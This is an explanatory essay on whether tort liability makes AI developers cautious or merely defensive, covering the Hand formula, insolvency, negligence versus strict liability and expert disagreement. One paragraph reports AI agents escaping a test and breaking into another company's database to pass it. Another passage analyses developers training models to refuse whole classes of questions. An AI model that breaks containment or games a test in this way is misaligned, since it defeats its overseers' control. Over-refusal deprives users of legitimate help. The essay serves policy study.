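# Whether liability for speculative catastrophic harms makes AI developers cautious or merely defensive

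## What is a speculative catastrophic harm, and what separates caution from defensive behaviour?

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone else, and victims enforce it by suing in a civil court. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems owe this duty like everyone else, but people disagree about how the threat of lawsuits affects them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a congressional committee in September 2026 that liability was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Others expect it to produce paperwork, withdrawn or unreleased products, and silence about dangers.

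One can expect liability to produce both caution and defensive behaviour. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the prospect of judgments and costly settlements pushes companies towards better safety practices. Two years later, Ramakrishnan warned in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the same prospect discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

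### How a tort claim works

A plaintiff (the party who sues) has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company's researchers test what a new model can do by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm gets through a weakness in the containment, spreads to millions of machines and destroys property. A hospital that sued would have to establish all four elements.

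Duty is easy to establish for physical harm. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and the company owes that care to anyone its work foreseeably endangers, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan notes, existing negligence law may offer no remedy. Breach means that the company fell short of the standard of care, the level of precaution a defendant must take to avoid being found negligent. Courts consider expert opinion on this and treat a violated safety statute or a neglected industry practice as strong evidence of breach.

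Causation may be harder for the hospital to prove. It has to trace its disabled machines to this worm and to the faulty containment, and the harm must have been foreseeable. In other cases, a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, or a criminal may have misused the model to cause the harm, and courts differ on whether the developer is then liable. Damage is the loss itself. It determines the compensatory damages, which repay the victim for that loss, and a court can add punitive damages to punish or deter egregious conduct. Most viable claims settle before a court awards damages.

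What the hospital must prove about the company's conduct depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the hospital wins only if the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to activities such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add others. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, under a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies by state. It would probably not help the hospital, since the worm came out of an internal test and the company had sold nothing. State courts also have not clearly resolved whether software is a product.

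Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey doubt that any single rule is enough and would apply negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the setting.

Unless legislators step in, judges govern AI harm in the United States through fifty state versions of the common law (law that courts build up case by case). President Trump signed an order in December 2025 asking for a federal framework that would override state AI laws (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025), but an executive order cannot itself override them (Kennedys, *A short primer to President Trump's executive order*). In October 2026 the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland,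 2026) reported that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thought existing liability law more effective than new regulation. On 9 October the president's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy all harm. The leniency it recommended in November was from regulators, for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks and report in good faith (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Existing law may leave some harms without a liable party. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an AI agent could do what would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". Members of Congress have drafted bills to close this gap.

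### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into algebra, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Let B be the burden of a precaution (what it costs), P the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and L the loss if the accident happens. Reasonable care requires the precaution when

B < P × L.

Hand's own P was the probability of the accident. Economists use the reduction in probability, because a precaution seldom removes the whole risk.

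Suppose a warehouse has a raised loading platform. In any year there is a 3% chance that a visitor falls from it, and a fall causes a loss of $200,000. A railing costs $2,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. It prevents 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 of expected loss a year, so an owner who leaves it out is negligent. Adding a safety net would cost another $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. The net would prevent only $1,000 of expected loss a year, so reasonable care does not require it.

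Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists these as the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the harm and the burden of adequate safeguards.

Strict liability gives the owner the same reasons as negligence to buy the railing and skip the net, but it changes who pays for the falls that still happen. A 1% annual chance of a $200,000 loss averages $2,000 a year. Under negligence, the injured visitors bear that loss because the owner took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the owner bears it and will close the platform if it earns less than $2,000 a year after its other costs. Strict liability therefore affects how much of a risky activity people do, called the activity level, as well as how carefully they do it.

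### Three features of a speculative catastrophic harm

Everyone in the warehouse example knows P and L, but nobody knows them for some of the harms that people fear from AI. A speculative catastrophic harm is a very large harm whose probability is low, disputed and not measurable from past events. "Speculative" describes the evidence, and the danger may still be real.

New York's RAISE Act is a convenient guide to how large a catastrophic harm is. The bill was intended to make developers of the most powerful models guard against "critical harms", which, according to a 2025 summary in AI Frontiers, included mass casualties and a billion dollars in damage.

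The probability is harder to estimate because there is no accident record to draw on. Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade "low" and put the maximum at 10%. Aviation engineers would not consider a 10% risk low, and many people think the true figure is close to zero.

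Uncertainty about probability can reverse the Hand formula's result. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and guards against a $100 billion catastrophe. If it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand, it is worth $100 million and reasonable care plainly requires it, but if it lowers the probability by one in a million, it is worth $100,000 and is a waste of money. Two competent experts could disagree about which estimate is right, and a court would have to choose between them. A company with less than $100 billion to lose has its own reason to understate the reduction.

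More familiar harms lack at least one of the three features. Drivers crash so often that insurers can estimate the odds closely, and each crash injures few people. A drug's side effect can injure thousands, and trials may miss it, but once patients take the drug, doctors can count the cases and opinions converge. Chatbot injuries are newer and the law on them is unsettled, but they resemble drug side effects more than catastrophes. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a chatbot, died by suicide in 2024. The parties argue about cause and fault, but the death has happened and the victim is identifiable. A developer with millions of users can also check their conversations for signs of distress to learn how common the problem is.

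Which harms count as speculative can change over time. In 2024, the worm that escapes from a test was a thought experiment. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test and into a database of Hugging Face, another AI company, to pass the test. This was a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but had the same source as a possible catastrophe. It is evidence that models can escape containment, but how likely an escape is to cause mass casualties remains as disputed as before.

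### Five responses to the threat of a lawsuit

A company that fears a lawsuit can respond in several ways, and it may well do all of these at once:

- It can take real precautions, measures that lower expected harm (probability times loss) by more than they cost. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is a candidate. So is staged release: Anthropic gave one powerful model first to a limited group, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure, and released it more widely afterwards.
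- It can add measures of low value, such as warnings nobody reads or reports whose main use is as an exhibit in court. AI Frontiers calls the result "accountability theatre".
- It can withdraw from an activity. This need not mean pulling a product. A developer may sell to businesses and stay away from consumers, or train its model to refuse a whole class of questions.
- It can avoid knowledge, by not running a test or not writing down the result. A document showing that staff foresaw a danger helps a plaintiff prove negligence, and Ramakrishnan adds that releasing a model in full knowledge of a highly significant risk might well justify punitive damages.
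- It can shift the cost to others, through contracts that make customers responsible, or through lobbying. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, as Bracken notes.

Bessent accused AI companies in general of the last of these, saying they wanted both a slowdown and a liability exemption. The charge fits the Illinois bill better than it fits the proposal he was answering. In the essay that prompted the exchange, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations while the industry worked on voluntary standards. On that description, victims would keep their right to sue.

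Any of the five may lower a company's legal bill, so a lower bill doesn't show that the company has been cautious. A measure is a real precaution if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs, even if the company's lawyers thought of it and fear of a lawsuit was the only motive. Defensive behaviour is a measure that a company takes to lower its legal exposure but that reduces expected harm by less than it costs, or not at all.

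The warehouse example shows how a sensible owner can end up acting defensively. The net costs $3,000 a year and prevents $1,000 of expected loss. But suppose jurors are impressed by nets, so having one saves the owner $5,000 a year in expected damages and legal fees. The owner will then have good reason to buy the net, even though it costs society $2,000 a year more than it saves.

Shifting the cost of a harm to another party usually does nothing to prevent the harm, but it can help when that party is better placed to prevent it. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that negligently adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient then gets a wrong diagnosis, it makes sense for the university to pay, because it could have prevented the error.

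### When withdrawal is caution and when it is waste

Withdrawal is the hardest of the five to judge, because the benefits people lose when a model doesn't answer are mostly invisible.

One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an overdose, and a few want to harm themselves. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the information for self-harm, it has reason to make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for users.

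Suppose the answers are worth $5 million a year to the people who ask, the developer collects only $1 million of this in fees, and misuse causes $2 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer compares its $1 million with the $2 million and trains the model to refuse. This prevents $2 million of expected harm but loses $5 million of benefit, so the refusal is wasteful. If the answers were worth only $1.5 million and the developer still collected $1 million, the same refusal would be caution. The developer compares the same two figures in both cases, so we can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is caution or waste.

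In *Powell v Fall*, an English case of 1880, the judge reasoned that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, the public is better off without it. This holds when the owner's earnings capture most of the machine's value. Ramakrishnan thinks they often do not, and gives vaccines as an example. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market even though they were worth far more to the public than to their makers. General-purpose AI models may be an extreme case of the same problem.

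Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. But a general grant of $10 million would not change the developer's decision in the dosage example, because the developer keeps the grant whether or not the model answers, and still saves $1 million by refusing. Only a subsidy tied to those particular answers would help, and it is hard to imagine an agency that could set thousands of such subsidies correctly.

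Negligence does better in principle, because the developer pays only when giving the answer was unjustified. But courts make mistakes and lawyers cost money, so developers still face some pressure to refuse, as Ramakrishnan concedes.

The trade-off looks different for the most dangerous capabilities. Withholding a model's ability to design new pathogens affects fairly few researchers, and even a slight fall in the probability of a pandemic is very valuable. But withholding a capability is cautious only if it reduces expected harm, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread among developers, including those outside the United States. If one company holds back a model that finds software flaws while a rival gives a similar one away, attackers lose very little, but the company's customers lose a tool they could have used to repair their systems.

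## Does liability still deter when the harm would exceed the developer's assets?

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. A company with $5 billion in assets would lose $5 billion whether it caused a $6 billion catastrophe or a $200 billion one. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

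Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that liability deters less when the possible harm exceeds a firm's assets. His main example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear power station, which could cause billions in losses. Because the utility counts only $100 million of the possible loss, it may build the station when everyone would be better off without it, and it may spend too little on safety if it does build.

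The Hand formula calls for a precaution when B < P × L. Under strict liability, a company whose assets A are smaller than L will take the precaution only when

B < P × A.

With assets of $5 billion and a possible loss of $200 billion, the company ignores 39/40 of what each precaution is worth.

Shavell thought that limited assets weaken deterrence less under negligence than under strict liability. Taking reasonable care frees a company from liability altogether under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability, so the company gains more from taking care under negligence. He proved that under negligence, companies take the right amount of care once their assets reach a threshold that is lower than the harm they might cause.

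### A $200 billion catastrophe and a $5 billion developer

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to AI. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and three safety regimes it could adopt. The first three columns below name the regimes and give his figures. The fourth adds each regime's cost to the expected harm. The fifth adds that cost to the developer's own expected loss under strict liability, where it can lose at most its $5 billion.

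| Safety regime | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer stops at the basic one because that is best for the developer, leaving a 1% chance of catastrophe.

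Under negligence, the outcome depends on which regime the court requires. If everyone knows that the court requires the advanced regime, the developer can comply for $50 million and owe nothing if the catastrophe happens, or it can negligently adopt the basic regime and expect to pay $60 million in all. It complies, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.5%. If the court instead requires the comprehensive regime, which is the ideal, compliance costs $200 million. The developer then chooses the basic regime at $60 million, and the risk is 1%, twice what it would be if the court required only the advanced regime.

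Under negligence, a developer with only $5 billion to lose has too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive safety regime, however good the court is. The regime costs $200 million, and a developer with no safety regime expects to lose only $100 million. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regime, and that its strength depends on how well courts track the reductions in risk. These figures show that this is too hopeful about the comprehensive regime.

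Companies with more assets have a stronger incentive to take precautions. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, a company complies once its assets exceed $30 billion, because the cost of the advanced regime plus the expected loss from a 0.5% chance of losing everything is then more than the comprehensive regime's $200 million cost. Under strict liability, the company would need more than $37.5 billion, since it must still pay for accidents that the comprehensive regime does not prevent. If the court instead requires the advanced regime, the threshold is $4 billion under negligence, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore deters better only for companies whose assets fall between the two thresholds for the required regime. A company with $100 billion would choose the comprehensive regime under either rule.

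Even this advantage depends on the company knowing what the court will require. Suppose the $5 billion developer adopts the advanced regime but believes there is a 50% chance that a jury will find it negligent anyway. Its expected cost rises to $62.5 million, which makes the basic regime cheaper again. Negligence loses its advantage once the developer puts that chance above 40%.

### What the leading developers have to lose

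*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, compares the finances of AI companies in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and market values in the trillions, so they would choose the comprehensive regime under either rule. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $300 billion, Elon Musk's xAI at $80 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, all also above $37.5 billion.

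Victims could collect less than an AI start-up's valuation, because most of what these companies own is algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of their staff. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so those staff can leave at any time. Trout thought that a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, might well bankrupt many of the start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if their investors were not scared off.

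For deterrence, though, a company's valuation matters more than its liquidation value. Shareholders in a $300 billion company have $300 billion to lose, even if a liquidator could sell its assets for only a tenth of that. Trout similarly objects that the simple theory counts only a company's current assets and leaves out its future profits.

Measured this way, the leading developers have enough at stake to pay for testing, monitoring and most other safeguards that cost millions, but not for the most expensive precautions against the largest catastrophes. Suppose delaying a model's release would lower the probability of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would be worth $5 billion to society, but a company worth $300 billion would pay at most $300 million for it. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn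 a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026), so $300 million is less than three days of its revenue.

Trout expected insolvency to be the main reason AI companies take too little care, but concluded that it was not. His intuition is that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share matters more. This is a reasonable guess about $20 billion accidents, but it is little guide to accidents that cost trillions, where even the richest developer would leave most of the loss to others.

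A rich company can also shield its assets from liability. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, point out that firms may arrange their corporate structure to do this, for instance by putting the dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway. Governments can also require companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out some companies that ought to operate.

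### Can negligence reach the decision to build or release a model?

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example would release its model regardless and chose only how safely to do so. Whether to release at all is a question of activity level, where strict liability has the same advantage as with the warehouse platform. The comprehensive regime still leaves $200 million in expected harm. A company able to pay in full would release the model under strict liability only if it earned more than $400 million, but under negligence it would need to earn only more than $200 million.

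In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that courts applying negligence will not close this gap. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have developed such a system at all. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he adds that some failures will come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so there will be no precaution that a court can say the company should have taken.

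Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball struck a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts seldom question a decision to drive, but thinks this is because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving, a tolerance that doesn't extend to releasing a model that may do serious harm in ways its maker can't predict. Juries also receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of activity levels. A company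 that told a jury it couldn't make its model safer would invite punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan is right that a court can find a release negligent, so Weil's claim that negligence can't cover the decision to release is too strong. But both precedents would make such a case hard to win. A general-purpose model that helps millions of people is unlikely to count as too harmful for anyone to use. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting a passer-by was so small. A developer could make the same argument about a catastrophe that many experts had thought very unlikely, although the plaintiff would answer that the possible harm was far greater.

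The first lawsuits give each of them some support. Developers plead that they took reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which one had pleaded that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company pointed to its testing and guardrails, which is the kind of argument Weil predicted. But the family also alleges that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Courts will probably hear far more claims that a model was released too early than that it should never have been built.

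Legislators could settle whether strict liability applies. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability for catastrophic harm. It would also rule out the defence that the model acted unexpectedly. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares frontier AI with blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful. Judges are unlikely to go this far without legislation. Ramakrishnan notes that an influential summary of American tort law excludes activities in common use from strict liability, which could exclude dangerous capabilities once they have spread.

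Strict liability loses most of its advantage over negligence in limiting activity levels when the developer cannot pay for the harm. Under strict liability, the $5 billion developer would adopt the basic regime and release its model if the release were worth more than $60 million to it, causing $2 billion in expected harm. Under negligence, with a court that requires the advanced regime, it would release the model if the release were worth more than $50 million, causing $1 billion in expected harm. The thresholds for release are close, but negligence halves the expected harm. The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore matters most for harms that a company like Alphabet could pay for.

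Another of Weil's arguments for strict liability holds up better when the developer can't pay for all the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that negligence gives companies no reason to look for new safety practices, because reasonable care requires only well-established ones. Suppose the $5 billion developer has the basic regime and could discover a free way to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. The discovery would save it an expected $45 million under strict liability, but nothing under negligence if courts already accept the basic regime as reasonable. Even $45 million is a small reward for something worth $1.8 billion to society, and Weil agrees that no court could collect damages for the largest catastrophes. He would add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed the larger danger.

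### Gambling, and too much care

A company close to ruin may want more risk, because others would bear most of the losses. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion left. It can wait and keep its money, or release a poorly tested model that has a 50% chance of earning $3 billion and a 50% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. If it releases the model, it ends up with either $4 billion or nothing, an average of $2 billion, which is twice what it would have by waiting. Society loses $3.5 billion on average. A rival with $20 billion would wait, because it would have to pay for the full $10 billion in harm. Neither strict liability nor negligence deters the start-up, since either can take only the $1 billion it is already willing to risk.

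A financially sound company can face a similar temptation if the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $5 trillion in damage under the more profitable option and $1 trillion under the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, because either would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the less harmful option might persuade a jury that it had been careful. If the developer has $500 billion to lose, improving its chances with the jury by ten percentage points is worth $500 million in expectation.

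*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains why liability has particular trouble limiting the size of a harm. Some precautions, such as a ship's navigation equipment, make an accident less likely, while others, such as lifeboats, limit the damage once it happens. An owner who would go bankrupt in any wreck gains nothing from lifeboats, but may gain a lot from better navigation.

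Suppose a ship has a 5% chance of being wrecked, and a wreck costs $100 million without lifeboats and $10 million with them. Lifeboats cost $1 million. Radar costs $800,000 and cuts the chance of a wreck to 1%. The best choice for society is to buy the lifeboats and skip the radar, at a total expected cost of $1.5 million. If the owner has only $30 million and is strictly liable, his expected cost is $1.1 million with radar alone and $1.5 million with lifeboats alone, so he buys only the radar. If he is instead liable only for negligence, and a court would find him negligent for having no lifeboats, he buys them because spending $1 million on them frees him from liability.

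An AI developer may have to choose between making a model less likely to escape and limiting the harm it could do if it escaped. If any catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, strict liability gives it no reason to spend money on limiting the harm. It may still spend heavily, even too heavily, on preventing an escape. A large safety budget therefore doesn't prove that a company is spending on the right precautions.

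In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) discovered another way that insolvency can produce too much care. Shavell had assumed that taking care does not use up the money available for damages. When it does, a company that spends a dollar on safety has a dollar less to hand over if an accident happens. As Miceli and Segerson explain, if the probability of an accident is p, that dollar costs the company only 1 − p dollars. With a 30% risk, the victims in effect pay 30 cents of each dollar of care, so the company may spend too much on care.

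This matters little for rare catastrophes, because with a 1% risk the subsidy is only one cent on the dollar. In Miceli and Segerson's model, a company overspends only if its assets after paying for care exceed (1 − p) times the harm, where p is the probability of the harm. For a $200 billion catastrophe with a 1% risk, that threshold is $198 billion, so a developer with $5 billion would not overspend. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, add that insolvency never leads to overspending on measures that only limit the damage.

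Economists also disagree about whether negligence works better than strict liability when companies can become insolvent. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, and *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) also challenges the usual view that negligence works better. Miceli and Segerson also assume that care costs money, but find that negligence produces the right level of care for a wider range of companies. This assumption makes almost no difference in Ramakrishnan's example, where subtracting the cost of each regime from the developer's $5 billion changes its expected costs by less than half a percent and leaves its choices the same.

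### What changes if managers fear for themselves

A company's managers make its decisions, and they can have much more or much less to lose than the company does. The analysis so far has ignored this difference by treating the company as a single person. Shavell suggested criminal penalties because people who would risk their assets may not risk prison, though he added that such penalties are costly to impose.

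Suppose the chief executive of the $5 billion developer owns 1% of its shares. She bears 1% of the cost of safety and 1% of the loss in a bankruptcy, so if she cares only about her shares, she chooses the basic regime, as the company would. If a catastrophe would also end her career or send her to prison, and she would pay $100 million to avoid that, she chooses the advanced regime. If she owned only 0.1% of the shares, she would choose the comprehensive regime, because other shareholders would pay nearly all of the $200 million.

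Fear of personal penalties can correct the neglect that insolvency causes, but it can also make managers too cautious. A manager with no shares has reason to approve any measure that makes her safer, however much it costs the company, and to block a useful model whose benefits would go to other people. Founders with large stakes are less likely to do this, but they may be too confident to respond much to any penalty. Trout thinks this overconfidence is common in the industry. A founder who believes the risk is a tenth of its true size will give the threat of prison a tenth of the weight it deserves.

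The liability rule affects how much influence lawyers have inside the company. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence a company's chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and more of the decisions fall to businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about the danger. Giving lawyers more influence makes the company safer if the practices they recommend reduce the risk, but more defensive if those practices only look good to a jury.

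Personal liability also adds little deterrence if the company promises to pay its executives' damages or buys insurance that does. Executives would still have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

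## What does reasonable care require when experts disagree about the danger?

Unlike the developer in Ramakrishnan's example, real developers don't know how far each safety regime would lower the risk, and neither do the courts that judge them afterwards.

Suppose a precaution against a $100 billion catastrophe costs $40 million. A pessimistic expert thinks it would remove a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which makes it worth $100 million. An optimistic expert thinks it would remove a 0.001% chance, which makes it worth $1 million. The Hand formula requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so the experts disagree about whether this one is required.

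A developer that can't tell who is right could average the two estimates. If it finds the experts equally credible, the precaution is worth $50.5 million and the developer should buy it. It should still buy it if it gives the pessimist only a 40% chance of being right. But with averaging, anyone with a high enough estimate could dictate what companies must spend. Suppose a third expert says the precaution would remove a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the developer gives this expert a 1% chance of being right. That opinion alone adds about $100 million to the precaution's value.

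American courts narrow a dispute between experts by asking whether the company could have foreseen the danger, which experts the jury may hear, and what the rest of the industry does. They have no rule requiring jurors to average the experts' estimates.

### Foreseeable dangers and admissible experts

A company does not have to guard against harm that no reasonable company could have foreseen. This rule seldom helps a developer whose model causes a kind of harm that experts had long warned about. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI experts warn of serious misuse and that many leading developers acknowledge the possibility, which makes it easier for a plaintiff to argue that such misuse was foreseeable. Foreseeable harm can still be too unlikely to require a precaution, as in *Bolton v. Stone*.

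Judges have some freedom in what they call foreseeable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair, and sometimes find ways to limit liability for enormous losses. A developer could therefore escape liability for reasons largely unrelated to how careful it was, even after a catastrophe.

A judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. In federal courts, under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge considers whether the expert's method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and how widely the field accepts it. Judges in some states, including New York, still apply the older rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923) and consider only whether the field generally accepts the method.

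A forecast that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe would be hard to admit under either rule, because nobody knows the error rate of such forecasts and the field doesn't agree on how to make them. An expert who ran a model through 100 containment tests and saw it escape three times would have a much better chance of testifying, because other researchers could repeat the tests. The same rules would keep a defence expert from testifying that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million. Jurors may therefore have to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost after hearing a lot about how the model failed and what could have stopped it, but very little about how likely a catastrophe had been.

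### When following the industry is not enough

Judges can avoid choosing between experts by looking at industry custom. If every competitor takes a precaution, it is probably worth taking, and a company that leaves it out needs to explain why. A company that did what everyone else did has a respectable defence, but it can still be found negligent.

The classic case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges off New Jersey when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner could say that most tug companies didn't supply one. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

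The Supreme Court of Washington went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen her eye doctors for years before they tested her for glaucoma, when she was 32 and had already lost much of her vision. Eye specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 people that young had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

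The court did not calculate the cost of routine testing. If a test cost $5, finding one case among 25,000 young patients would cost $125,000. That may be a reasonable price for saving someone's sight, but the cost per patient saved would be higher, because doctors would also have to follow up false alarms and would find some patients too late to help. The specialists' custom may therefore have been reasonable. Courts elsewhere have mostly declined to follow *Helling*, and doctors who keep to professional custom are usually safe from liability.

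In both cases the precaution was cheap and nobody seriously disputed the danger. Sailors knew that storms sank barges, and eye doctors knew how common glaucoma was. These precedents would help a plaintiff suing a developer that left out an inexpensive filter for requests about making pathogens, even if its rivals had left it out too. They would help much less if the developer had declined to postpone a release when the delay would have cost billions and its rivals considered the danger remote.

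Custom is also a weaker guide in AI than in towing or medicine. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so their common practices may reflect competition more than accumulated experience. A developer can plead, as OpenAI has, that its testing was state of the art, but under *The T. J. Hooper* a court may still decide that the whole industry tested too little.

### Dangers unknown at the time of sale

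Product liability raises a harder version of the problem, which is whether a manufacturer should pay for a danger that nobody could have known about when it sold the product.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases, and the families of workers who had died, sued manufacturers for failing to warn them of the danger. The manufacturers replied that for many of the years in question, medical experts had not known of the danger to people who installed insulation. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that making them pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also wanted to spare juries a confusing argument about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

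Two years later, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own facts in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), where a woman sued over an antibiotic that had discoloured her teeth when she was a child. It held that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a danger only if it knew or should have known of that danger. But the court required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been reasonably available, and expected it to keep up with its field as an expert would.

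In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California also allowed manufacturers to argue that nobody could have known of the danger. The court then considered a manufacturer that decides in good faith that no warning is necessary because its own tests contradict other scientists' findings. Under negligence, the manufacturer may escape liability because its decision was reasonable, but under strict liability it should still have warned if the best available science had revealed the risk.

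A developer that disagrees with outside researchers would therefore face more legal risk in a California product liability case than in a negligence case, if the court treated its model as a product. But even a perfect warning does little to prevent a catastrophe. Most victims of an engineered pandemic, for example, would never have used the model or read its terms.

Claims about a product's design depend less on warnings. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test gives experts something concrete to discuss. Even if their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred, they might agree that a filter would have blocked 95% of dangerous requests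 without annoying many users.

Product liability law helps a plaintiff much less when nobody knows how to make the model safer. The plaintiff then has no alternative design to point to, unless they argue that a weaker model or no model at all would have been better. The *Restatement* does allow liability without an alternative design when a design is manifestly unreasonable because it is very dangerous and has almost no social value, but a general-purpose model would hardly qualify. American product liability is therefore weakest against the dangers that worry Weil most, which current science cannot prevent.

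### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

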